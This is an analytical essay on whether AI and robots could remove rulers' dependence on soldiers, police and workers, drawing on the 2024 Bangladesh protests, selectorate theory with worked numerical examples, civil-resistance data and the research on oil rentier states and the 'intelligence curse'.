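# Repression without human enforcers: AI, selectorate theory and the intelligence curse

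## Why rulers have depended on soldiers, police and workers

Rulers have depended on enforcers, such as soldiers, police, guards and officials, to carry out their orders against the population, and on workers to produce the wealth that pays the enforcers. Members of both groups can refuse, and rulers have had to take that into account. Since at least 2016, some researchers have argued that AI could take over the work of both groups, and that rulers would then lose one of their main reasons for restraint. The argument draws on political science research into how leaders stay in office and on studies of states that depend on oil revenue.

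Bangladesh in 2024 is a recent case in which refusal mattered. Students began protesting after the High Court restored a rule that reserved 30 percent of public jobs for descendants of independence fighters. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's government sent armed party supporters against them, then police and paramilitaries with military rifles, and, in late July, 27,000 soldiers to enforce a curfew. As many as 1,400 people may have died, according to the UN human rights office's inquiry, *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025). On 3 August junior officers told the army chief that they did not want to shoot at protesters. On the evening of 4 August the army chief and other security officials still assured Hasina that they could hold the capital. The next day hundreds of thousands of people marched into Dhaka. The police fired on them, but the army and the border guards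 mostly let them pass. By about 2 p.m. Hasina was leaving the city by helicopter.

Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal (2024), in *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate*, cite two serving officers who said that the army chief and his generals decided that same night, 4 August, that troops would not open fire on civilians. If both accounts are right, the promise to hold Dhaka and the decision not to shoot came within hours of each other.

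Hasina had an agency problem. A ruler has to act through subordinates who have their own interests and may not obey. Hasina wanted the crowd stopped, but the officers who would have had to stop it could expect to live afterwards among the families of the dead, and perhaps to stand trial if the government fell anyway. A ruler also tends to learn late who will obey, because an officer who plans to refuse has good reason to keep quiet until the order comes. Enforcers defect when they refuse orders, stand aside or change sides. Most of the Bangladeshi army only stood aside, which was enough to bring Hasina down.

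Rulers have long tried to keep their security forces loyal by paying them well, setting one force to watch another, or recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they will face. The 2026 forum essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* mentions the last of these. All three methods cost money, and most add people whom the ruler also has to keep loyal.

### What rulers need, and the argument that AI removes the need

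Rulers have needed revenue, force, and the support of whoever could remove them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that most governments live largely on taxes from their citizens, and that even collecting those taxes takes a good deal of voluntary compliance. Such a state has reason to school its people and keep them reasonably content. The paper also describes two limits on a government's use of force. If it does too much harm to its security forces, or to the part of the population they come from, they may overthrow it or let someone else do so. Individual soldiers and officers can also use their own judgement about an order. Finally, rulers need the support of the generals, ministers, party bosses or voters without whom they would fall. Political scientists call the essential supporters the winning coalition. These needs overlap. When the Bangladeshi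 army stood aside, Hasina lost her force and her most important supporter at once.

The argument about AI then goes as follows.

1. Rulers need people to produce revenue, to apply force and to keep them in office.
2. People whom a ruler needs can refuse. Workers can strike, soldiers can stand aside, allies can back a rival.
3. Rulers therefore hold back from some orders and grant some benefits, because refusal would cost them more.
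4. AI and robots become able to do the work, the watching and the fighting, at a price rulers can pay.
5. Rulers then no longer need most people, so refusal costs them little.
6. The check in step 3 disappears, and only goodwill or some unrelated obstacle still restrains the ruler.

The first three steps are claims about history, and the fourth is a forecast. Step 5 is easy to accept too quickly, because it holds only if every kind of dependence ends. A ruler with a robot army still has to worry about workers if the state lives on income tax, and a ruler funded entirely by data centres still has to worry about the guards if they are human.

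Most of the argument about force is at least ten years old. The debate over autonomous weapons had been mainly about war between states when Heather Roff, in Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016), asked how such weapons would help a dictator at home. She started from the theory that leaders survive by rewarding the people who keep them in power. A leader who can oppress those people cheaply and reliably has less reason to reward them, and weapons need no reward. Roff considered the objection that every regime needs a bureaucracy, and bureaucrats want something in return. She answered that every system of terror so far has relied on human beings, who are corruptible and fickle, so past regimes tell us little about one that doesn't. She was less sure whether people would eventually rise up against constant surveillance and terror, as a second objection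 holds.

A reader's comment under Roff's post describes a more modest version that doesn't require such a leap. In it, riot-control robots still need human operators, but there could be fewer of them, working in a handful of buildings, out of physical danger, with everything they do recorded digitally and a few armed loyalists watching them. The ruler would still depend on these people, but they would be much easier to control.

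Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument to the whole state. In their account, governments automate their armies and offices because rival states are doing it and because it is cheaper, so rulers come to depend less on citizens even if none of them wants tyranny. They also see an attraction for rulers who do want control, since AI officials take no bribes, build no power base and have no convictions to act on. They add that this holds only if someone has successfully controlled the AI systems. If the machines that replace unreliable soldiers are also unreliable, the ruler still has an agency problem.

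The best-known statement of this argument is "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay published on 26 January 2026 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wrote that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be", whereas autocracies that run on AI would not have those limits. He also worries that in democracies, a drone army that needs only a few operators could bypass the safeguards that keep soldiers from turning on their own country. The essay includes the economic half of the argument too, that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings.

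Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, who study censorship and propaganda in China, were more guarded when Truex asked them about Amodei's claim in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*. Roberts agreed that AI could ease the agency problem in surveillance, since a government could get its information from a machine instead of from people with their own incentives. But both expected citizens to adapt and use the same tools, and Pan doubted that anyone yet knows which side gains more. They had also heard confident predictions that social media would weaken authoritarian governments.

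### How often enforcers refuse

Steps 2 and 3 hold only if refusal has actually removed rulers from power. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2008) covers all 323 known major resistance campaigns, violent and nonviolent, from 1900 to 2006. Chenoweth analysed nearly 160 variables, including who took part and how capable the state was. She had expected violence to work better, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), but she and Stephan found that 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 percent of violent ones. Among campaigns that faced a crackdown, nonviolent ones were about six times as likely to succeed.

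Their explanation is largely about the people around the ruler. Chenoweth and Stephan (2016) wrote in a later newspaper article that nonviolent campaigns drew about 11 times as many participants on average as armed uprisings. A large and varied crowd is more likely to pull officials and security forces away from the leadership, while an armed campaign gives those forces a reason to shoot back. The two researchers say explicitly that nonviolent campaigns do not work by softening the opponent's heart. Amodei's mechanism is different because it depends on how inhumane people are willing to be. If soldiers defect mainly because the leader is losing support around them, conscience may have limited repression less than he supposes, though the ruler's need for soldiers matters just as much.

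These comparisons are observational, so they cannot establish what caused what. *Why Nonviolence Works*, a website by Civic Resilience, gives a multiplier of 46 for the success of nonviolent campaigns that trigger defections in the security forces. The website is a weak source for so large a number, and even a correct number would be hard to interpret, since soldiers desert a government partly because they can see it is losing. The data also stop in 2006, and nonviolent campaigns have been less successful in recent decades than in the 1990s.

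Crowds also don't bring down most of the dictatorships that fall. Kling's *1984 finally has arrived* quotes a count of the 44 authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017. Protests unseated 10 of them. Another 19 lost power through elections, many of which came after mass protests, so fear of crowds may have contributed to those losses too. The remaining 15 fell in other ways.

Enforcers often obey. In June 1989 Chinese troops shot their way into central Beijing, killed at least several hundred people and ended weeks of protest. One officer's refusal has little effect if his replacement obeys. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators, but his superiors replaced him and the troops went in anyway.

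In Iran, the recent case, protests over the collapsing economy began on 28 December 2025, according to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported a UN rapporteur's findings that from 8 January the security forces used far more lethal force, including machine guns on vehicles and rifles fired from high positions. The mission's chair said that it appeared to be the deadliest crackdown since the 1979 revolution, according to UN Geneva (2026). The government put the dead at 3,117. HRANA, a news agency run by Iranian human rights activists, had confirmed at least 7,015 deaths by 15 February, including 214 among the security forces, and was still reviewing 11,744 more. The regime survived the protests. In October, according to Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026), it had also withstood months of American and Israeli attacks, and its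 security apparatus was still hunting down protesters.

The cases of Beijing and Iran are consistent with step 1, since both governments badly needed their soldiers, but they weaken step 2. Human enforcers have been willing to kill thousands of people, and where that is so, AI removes a check that was not working. Even in Bangladesh, the army stood aside only after weeks of killing. However, some of the check's effect does not appear in data on uprisings, because a ruler who suspects that the army would refuse to carry out a massacre may never order one.

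### Mass armies, educated workers and the vote

Why rulers gave people the vote and why they refrain from shooting them are separate questions. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the research on why elites would share power and finds little support for the idea that they did so out of fear of armed citizens. Across countries, gun ownership and democracy are barely correlated. Libyans were fairly well armed under Gaddafi, with 15.5 guns per 100 people, but bringing him down still took NATO air power.

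Two other explanations have more support in the review. The first is war. Rulers who needed mass armies to fight other states could raise them more easily if they offered political rights in return, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. Rulers also had to pay for wars, and citizens wanted a say in exchange for higher taxes. The second explanation is industrialization. Factory economies needed educated workers, which made mass schooling attractive to the people in power and gave workers bargaining power.

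This ranking calls for caution. Von Knebel looks only at transitions that rulers led or helped along and leaves out revolutions, where fear is likely to show most clearly. The review also cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany widened the vote to head off unrest. And gun ownership is a poor measure of how dangerous a crowd is, since the marchers in Dhaka won because most of the army would not shoot.

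The timing also poses a problem for the link between mass armies and democracy. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* gives the usual account, that gunpowder shifted power from armoured horsemen to whoever could raise the most men, and warns that robot soldiers could reverse this. A commenter objects that bows, pikes and guns had convincingly beaten cavalry by about 1500, centuries before most people anywhere could vote. Others suggest that the important factor is whether the decisive soldiers are skilled and hard to replace, as the rowers of Athenian warships were. Mass armies probably helped to spread the vote, but they cannot have been enough on their own.

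If von Knebel is right about the past, automating workers is more dangerous than automating soldiers. The review ranks the automation of labour, with the inequality it could bring, as the greatest threat to democracy, and treats automated armies and cheaper repression as contributing factors. That ranking doesn't match the attention that killer robots get.

The two threats are hard to separate, though. In the discussion under the rifleman essay, one commenter argues that no number of robots can secure a country's mines against a truly hostile population, and that a ruler without legitimacy can draw almost nothing from a modern economy. Another replies that this matters less once robots and raw materials, rather than people, produce the wealth. The first commenter disagrees, except in the case of a ruler prepared to kill or drive out everyone who lives there. A third says the disagreement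 depends on whether a ruler is willing to do that. Iran's rulers showed considerable willingness to kill or drive people out in January 2026, using human soldiers, though on a far smaller scale than the first commenter described.

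## Selectorate theory and a shrinking circle of supporters

Heather Roff started from selectorate theory, which is set out most fully in *The Logic of Political Survival*, a 2003 book by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow. The book divides the residents of any country into nested groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone who has a formal say in choosing the leader or could become one of the leader's essential supporters. The winning coalition, W, is the group within the selectorate whose support is essential to the leader. S and W also stand for the sizes of the two groups.

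The sizes of the selectorate (S) and the winning coalition (W) vary a great deal. In a directly elected presidency, S is roughly all adults and W is half of them, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*. A British-style prime minister needs half the voters in half the districts, so W is about a quarter of S. A military junta has a small selectorate and an even smaller coalition of senior officers. Other dictatorships have a small W but a large S, because the ruler could pick supporters from much of the population.

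Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, which only supporters receive, or with public goods, which everyone receives. Leaders keep whatever they don't need to spend on staying in office. Private goods get more expensive with every additional supporter, while a public good such as clean air costs the same however many people the leader has to please. So leaders with large coalitions tend to provide public goods, and those with small coalitions tend to provide private goods such as padded contracts for cronies and luxuries for officers.

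A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. A leader has revenue R = 100, spends x on public goods and pays g to each of W supporters, so x + Wg = R. Each supporter's payoff is g + k ln x, where k measures how much supporters care about public goods, and the logarithm means that each further unit is worth less than the one before. Moving one unit from pay to public goods lowers each supporter's pay by 1/W and raises the value they get from public goods by k/x. The best split is where the two are equal, at x = kW. With k = 0.1 and an equally selfish leader in each case, public goods take 50 of the 100 when W is 500, 10 when W is 100, and 1 when W is 10. Each supporter's pay rises from 0.1 to 0.9 to 9.9.

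### Why a small coalition stays loyal

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, model a contest in which a challenger tries each period to win over at least one member of the leader's coalition. A single defection is enough to bring the leader down. The challenger can offer to spend all of the government's revenue at once but may still fail to outbid the incumbent, because a defector has only a W/S chance of staying in the coalition once the new leader has finished choosing it. Every leader prefers some supporters to others for personal reasons, and a new leader who feels secure will replace people who were merely useful with people he likes. The incumbent has already done this, so the current supporters know they are among his favourites.

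A second illustration leaves out public goods. A loyal supporter receives g in every period. A defector receives R/W once and afterwards has a W/S chance of g in each period. If d is the weight that people put on the next period compared with the present one, a supporter stays loyal when

g ≥ (1 − d)R / [W(1 − dW/S)].

Multiplying by W gives the total the leader must pay for loyalty, (1 − d)R / (1 − dW/S). With R = 100 and d = 0.9, the total is as follows.

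| W | S | Total bill | Pay per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 18.2 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 11.0 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10.1 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 18.2 | 1.82 |

Shrinking the coalition from 500 to 100 saves the leader a lot of money, but further cuts save little. The total cost levels off near 10 because a challenger can always promise a full period's revenue to whoever can hand over the state, whether ten people or one. The last row of the table shows why S matters. Ten supporters whom the leader could replace with only ten others cost as much as 500 supporters drawn from a thousand.

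Data on how long leaders last fit this account fairly well. In the survival study, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated that for a leader with the smallest type of coalition, the risk of removal after five years is less than a sixth of what it was in his first month, presumably because his supporters know by then whether he will keep them in the coalition. For leaders with the largest type, the risk falls by only 4 percent. A small-coalition leader's risk also rises by about 4 percent with each year of age, while a large-coalition leader's age has no detectable effect. One would expect this if supporters are loyal for the sake of future payments, which an ailing dictator may not live to make.

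### Few supporters and no supporters

Writers on AI risk often have in mind a leader who needs no coalition at all. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that military and government leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, and so seize power without any human supporters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power, for much the same reason.

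Selectorate theory is of little use for that case because it assumes that nobody rules alone. *Selectorate Theory*, a summary on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, states this premise. In the second illustration, going from ten supporters to one saves the leader less than 0.1. Going from one to none saves the remaining 10 and also ends the danger of a palace coup. The leader can stop paying supporters only if none of them can unseat the leader. A ruler who has a robot army but depends on a single engineer must still pay that engineer and could still be overthrown by them.

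AI could do most of the damage to the population without making rulers independent of everyone. In the first illustration, public goods have already fallen from 50 to 1 by the time W reaches 10, so getting rid of the last ten supporters could take away only that 1. By the same reasoning, a dictator who already depends on a handful of people has few public goods left to cut, and countries where W is still large have the most to lose.

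In those countries, though, W depends on election law. Automating factories or armies doesn't remove voters from an elected president's coalition. W falls only if a leader can ignore a lost election, which requires enough force and enough obedience from whoever controls it. Shrinking a large W to a very small one would therefore take something like the coup that Forethought describes, which it thinks is possible even in established democracies.

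### What automation does to the coalition

Most of the people whose jobs AI might take over were never in the winning coalition (W). *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) reports that towards the end of East Germany, its political police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants watching a population of 16 million. Hardly any of those 280,000 people had a say in who led the country. The party's Politburo, a body of about two dozen people, voted Erich Honecker out in October 1989. Replacing the informants with software would have saved an enormous amount of labour and left W unchanged.

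Ordinary police and soldiers affect the winning coalition (W) indirectly. A general is an essential supporter because thousands of people follow his orders and he could tell them to stay in barracks. They could also stay there without being told, as most of the Bangladeshi army did. If machines take orders directly from the ruler, the general has no forces to withhold and is no longer part of the winning coalition, even if he keeps his rank and privileges.

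Generals can foresee being replaced by machines. Leaders generally want a smaller coalition, but a supporter who expects to lose his place has a strong reason to join a challenger first. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that leaders have to purge supporters without warning, and they give the example of Saddam Hussein. Six days after becoming president of Iraq in July 1979, he called the country's leading officials to a meeting, announced that he had discovered a plot, and read out the names of 68 supposed conspirators one at a time. Guards led them away, and the officials who remained cheered. Of the 68, 22 were later executed. A robot army takes years to build and is hard to keep secret from the defence ministry, so a ruler who wants to replace his generals with one would give them plenty of warning. He might avoid this problem by letting each general believe that the machines will replace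 somebody else.

Automation may also add people to W. Whoever builds the systems, supplies the chips or holds the passwords could become essential, and there may be few qualified replacements. This is the case in the last row of the table, where the leader must pay a small coalition well because the pool of replacements is small too. If AI makes the necessary expertise common, the pool grows and the leader can again pay these people less.

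Something like this may be under way in China. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026), José Kaire, a political scientist at Arizona State University, points out that one of Xi Jinping's closest allies heads the commission overseeing science and technology, and that the state promotes AI firms aligned with Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire suggests that if the industry produces a new elite that owes its success to the leader, it could become an alternative base of support and leave him less constrained by established insiders. He adds that the extent of this is not yet known.

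In the model, Xi would gain even if the winning coalition (W) stayed the same size. New candidates for the coalition enlarge the selectorate (S), which makes current members easier to replace. In the second illustration, with W at 100, raising S from 200 to 1,000 cuts the loyalty bill from 18.2 to 11.0. So AI could strengthen a ruler by widening the pool of possible supporters long before it makes any supporter unnecessary.

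The effect on ordinary people is less clear. Kaire's main research is on dictators who opened up their economies, and he finds that about half of all autocracies became more repressive after doing so. He argues that party officials and officers feared the new business class, and that leaders who depended on these insiders reassured them by cracking down on the opposition. Leaders with weak elites did not need to do this. By this logic, an AI boom might bring more repression while insiders are still strong enough that leaders must placate them, and remove one motive for repression once they weaken.

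### How the theory has fared in tests

The 2003 book tested its predictions on many outcomes, including growth, literacy and life expectancy, and W seemed to matter for almost all of them. But most countries with large coalitions are democracies, and W correlates at about 0.8 with standard democracy scores. The four authors therefore had to show that W had an effect separate from that of democracy.

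Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious mistake in how the four controlled for democracy. The four had subtracted from each country's democracy score the part that W and S could predict, and controlled only for the remainder. This credits W with everything that W and democracy have in common. Clarke and Stone proved that it gives the same estimate for W as leaving democracy out altogether.

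They then reran the tests with the actual democracy scores. Of 70 estimated effects, 28 lost statistical significance and another 5 were significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of W in 64 of the 70. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions add about 13.5 years of life expectancy was more than four times too high. The sign flipped for government spending, so larger coalitions were associated with lower spending.

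Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who wrote the book, conceded the error in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008) and ran new tests that controlled only for the elements of democracy not already contained in W. This time W was significant in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public and private goods, and it explained more of the variation than the other elements did for 25 of them. Much of the dispute is about what it means to hold democracy constant, because they build W partly from the components of a democracy score. Controlling for the whole score removes some of the variation in W itself, while controlling only for the remainder attributes to W whatever the two share. Large coalitions and good public services are correlated, but these data can't settle whether coalition size is the cause.

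For the argument about AI, the measurement of W is a bigger problem than the statistics. A country gets one point each for having a non-military regime, a chief executive who did not inherit the job or win it in a rigged election, open recruitment to that job, and competitive parties. So W takes only five values, and none of the points involves counting supporters. A dictator who went from needing a hundred generals to needing ten would get the same score. S takes three values, based on how the legislature is chosen, and Clarke and Stone note that W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99. These measures make it very hard to test whether a low W/S makes supporters loyal separately from the effect of W, although the survival study found that leaders with a larger S last longer.

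Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, later built a better measure of W from the indicators of V-Dem, a project that rates democracy around the world. They compared it with eight common measures of regime type on 30 policy outcomes, and it generally predicted them better, including among dictatorships alone. This partly answers the complaint that W is just another word for democracy. But Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also helped develop the theory, and a better fit doesn't establish a cause. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* raises a problem that no index removes. It questions whether the concepts are much use in autocracies where formal rules for changing leaders are missing or meaningless, since it is then unclear who belongs to the selectorate or the winning coalition.

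East Asia fits the theory poorly. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, argue that if coalition size decided everything, every communist state should look like North Korea. China and Vietnam instead combined rule by a small coalition with fast growth and large falls in poverty, as South Korea and Taiwan had done under authoritarian governments. Gallagher and Hanson explain this by arguing that who is in the coalition matters as well as how many. Selectorate theory treats all supporters as wanting the same things, but these regimes had insiders who gained from development.

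This is probably the most important correction for anyone applying the theory to AI. A small circle of supporters can want policies that benefit millions of people. But if East Asian elites favoured schools and clinics because growth required capable workers, AI that replaces workers would weaken that motive even if the circle stayed the same size.

### Revolt and untaxed revenue

In the 2003 model, people outside the selectorate can't revolt and can hurt a ruler only by working less when taxes get too high. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2008 extension adds a revolutionary who promises a more democratic system, and citizens who weigh what they might gain against their chance of winning.

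A revolt's chance of success depends on what the government provides. A free press, freedom of assembly and open government help people to find out what their rulers are doing and to organise against them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call these core public goods or, in later work, coordination goods. Leaders who fear a revolt can either expand public goods, so that people have less reason to rebel, or suppress coordination goods, so that a rebellion is less likely to succeed. In their numerical example, revolt is a threat only when the winning coalition (W) has between 39 and 662 members. Below that range people are too badly informed and isolated to organise, and above it they are too content to want to. Within the range, the leader does better to suppress coordination goods when W is 494 or less and to expand public goods when it is larger.

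Suppression reduces tax revenue, because people who can't communicate or move freely produce less. A leader with "free resources", such as oil income or foreign aid, relies less on taxes and can close newspapers and ban meetings with little loss. Free resources also make revolt more tempting, since citizens receive almost none of the money under a small coalition and would receive far more under a large one. The leader therefore has to suppress harder.

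Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Where unrest was growing and W was at its smallest, extra oil or aid income worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with a fall in core public goods of about a fifth of a standard deviation over five years. The pattern was weaker where unrest was declining, and countries with large coalitions showed no such effect. The effect on institutions was small: the same amount of oil income shrank W by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In their later survival study, they found that untaxed revenue worth 10 percent of GDP roughly halved a small-coalition leader's risk of losing office, but neither oil nor aid had a significant effect when they measured the two separately in the same model.

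These results are only suggestive. The authors call their own measure of revolutionary threat primitive. It counts events such as riots, demonstrations and general strikes, but general strikes also appear in their index of core public goods, as a sign of free assembly, so the same events help define both the threat and the response. They did get similar results when they replaced the index with a standard civil liberties score. Gallagher and Hanson raise a deeper objection. The model treats all public goods as a single quantity, so a leader who builds schools must also loosen censorship, yet China has built schools while keeping its censorship in place.

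If AI mainly helps rulers against crowds, the extension of the theory suggests that they will rely on a smaller coalition of supporters. Smith (2022) summarises the theory's prediction that leaders widen the coalition when they mostly fear revolt and shrink it when they mostly fear a coup. Surveillance that made mass protest hopeless, but could not reveal what the inner circle was thinking, would leave coups as the main danger.

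The theory's account of revenue applies more directly to AI. Revenue from AI would be a free resource in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's sense if it didn't depend on citizens' work. Citizens would then also lose the only leverage they had in the 2003 model, because working less wouldn't reduce the ruler's revenue. A government funded by data centres could shut down the press at little expense, as long as the data centres didn't need the people it was silencing.

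## The intelligence curse and the comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of linked essays, Drago and Laine (2025) worry mainly about a government that lives on AI revenue. They argue that "powerful actors", meaning states, companies and large bureaucracies, look after ordinary people for two reasons. People offer a return on investment, because they pay taxes or earn profits for an employer. They also affect who keeps power, because they can vote or credibly threaten the regime.

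The return on investing in people explains much of what people like about rich countries. Kulveit and colleagues made the same point about schools in states that depend on taxes, and Drago and Laine extend it to roads, honest courts and support for people who take risks. Companies behave similarly. Free laundry probably adds little to a technology firm's revenue, but it may stop an engineer from leaving for a competitor.

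Drago and Laine's argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. Labour-replacing AI arrives, meaning AI and robots that do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people. Firms that keep paying people lose to firms that don't.
2. Income moves from wages to the owners of AI systems, chips, energy and land.
3. States collect less from taxing wages and more from taxing AI companies and the firms that use their systems.
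4. Educating people, or supporting them while they are out of work, no longer raises anyone's revenue.
5. States and companies stop paying for these things, and people who can't earn a living have to rely on charity.

Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. They don't think it depends on machines being better at every job. Most parents would probably still want a human teacher, for example, but the state would have no financial reason to fund the school.

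Step 5 is the weakest in a democracy, where people who have lost their wages can still vote and could demand a share of the AI taxes. Drago and Laine reply that states compete, so a state that spends its AI taxes on a basic income could fall behind one that spends them on more AI. They accept that culture and institutions change slowly and that an incentive doesn't guarantee an outcome, but they expect incentives to prevail in the long run.

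Drago and Laine also say that one sign of the curse taking hold would be other countries' government revenue starting to look like that of resource-rich countries. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, Saudi Arabia gets 75 percent, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. By comparison, taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries with varied economies.

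The share of its revenue that a government gets without taxing people's work is evidently a weak guide, on its own, to how it will treat them. Norway and Congo have almost the same share, yet Norway is one of the best places in the world to live and Congo is one of the five poorest countries.

Still, Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. An oil state needs people to run its ministries and army, whereas AI and robots could replace soldiers and officials as well as other workers. AI also keeps improving, so it may later threaten any jobs that remain. And oil runs out, which gives even a selfish ruler some reason to develop other industries that depend on people. Drago and Laine cite Saudi Arabia's attempt to diversify its economy, and the reforms to the treatment of women that came with it. They see no such long-term pressure on a state that gets its income from AI.

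### Rentier states and democracy

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and taxes its people's work very little. Hossein Mahdavy wrote the earliest modern study of one in 1970, mostly about Iran, and a 1987 volume edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani turned the idea into a research field. In this theory, rulers use oil money to keep taxes low and provide generous welfare, and the population puts up with having little say in government.

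That is a different prediction from Drago and Laine's. Eibl and Hertog (2023) point out in *From Rents to Welfare* that the idea that oil rulers neglect their people comes mostly from later mathematical models, including Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's work on untaxed revenue. In those models, rulers keep the money because educated, healthy citizens add little to the rulers' income and are more likely to cause trouble. So there are two claims to test: that oil money deprives people of their political voice, and that it deprives them of schools and clinics. The evidence for the first is much better.

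The resource curse is the tendency of resource-rich countries to have worse growth or worse government. Researchers dispute its size and causes. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, both inside and outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar association, but exports of other commodities did not. Ross considered three explanations. Oil governments can buy off demands for democracy with low taxes and patronage, they can afford stronger security forces, and oil wealth may not bring the changes in education and work that usually promote democracy.

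Comparing countries can mislead, however, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed individual countries over long periods, with some data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources. In many of their tests, resources even seemed to help democracy.

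Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis on the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. Like Haber and Menaldo, they found no strong evidence of a curse before then, but they found that oil strongly inhibited democratization afterwards. From 1980 to 2002, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 worth of oil per person a year. With a threshold of $500, the ratio was five to one.

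The proposed explanation is that oil profits began going to the state. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies captured most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. During the 1970s, governments nationalized the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. If this is right, oil in the ground does little political harm until the government controls the income from it.

Two later studies with quite different methods also found that oil harms democracy. Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, used the location of sedimentary basins, the rock formations where oil can form, to isolate the part of oil production that geology explains. Oil reduced democracy, weakened the state's ability to tax and increased corruption. Cassidy's simpler estimates often understated the harm, which suggests that better-governed countries are more likely to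 become oil producers.

Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied what happens when oil production declines. They aligned 36 countries by the year their oil production per person peaked, and compared each country's democracy score with the general trend among the 36. Relative to that trend, scores were flat before the peak and about 9 points higher, on a 100-point scale, 15 years after it. The rise was about 13 points in countries where production peaked after 1980, and smaller and statistically insignificant where it peaked earlier. In the first decade after the peak, government revenue fell by about 10 percentage points of GDP in the countries with data, and protests for democracy became more common.

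Something else that coincided with the peaks could explain the result, though the authors think this unlikely. If they are right, the result supports Drago and Laine's point about depletion. These countries became more democratic as their oil income dried up, and AI income might never dry up. Individual rulers also benefit from oil while it lasts. *Resource curse or resource blessing* (Vowles, 2020) cites research which found that leaders in office during a major discovery stayed in power longer, and that the effect was strongest more than ten years after the discovery.

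The evidence for the economic half of the curse is weaker. Drago and Laine describe resource-rich countries as having slower growth and more poverty, but Cassidy found that oil raised GDP per person without significantly harming the rest of the economy. Most studies link resources to worse health or education, but Eibl and Hertog explain that many of these studies are biased against oil states because they hold GDP per person constant. They therefore compare a country that is rich only because of oil with one that got rich in other ways, when the useful comparison is with the same country without its oil. The few studies that avoid this problem found that resources improved health and education.

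### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Averages can also hide large differences between countries. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the rulers who controlled that money came to power. In Oman, child deaths fell 94 percent, from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. For Equatorial Guinea, Eibl and Hertog give infant deaths instead, which fell 59 percent, from 263 to 109.

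Oil had not made Oman's previous ruler generous. Sultan Said had been receiving oil income since the mid-1960s, but his 1968 budget gave 75 percent to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He thought schooling produced rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

An uprising began anyway, in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. It became openly Marxist and set out to liberate the whole country, and in 1970 a second group attacked towns in the north. That July the sultan's son Qaboos overthrew his father with British backing. Within days he ordered schools, clinics and water supplies, and the number of schools in Oman rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. He also kept increasing military spending, which oil money made possible, and by 1976 he had beaten the rebels.

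Eibl and Hertog conclude that oil rulers become generous when an organized mass movement threatens to take over the central government. To see whether this holds outside Oman, they compared countries that faced such a movement with combinations of countries that did not, weighted to match them before the threat began. In oil-rich countries that faced a threat, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than in the matched combinations over the next 15 years, and access to education and health care became more equal. Such threats had no consistent benefit in countries without much oil, and separatist movements had no consistent benefit anywhere.

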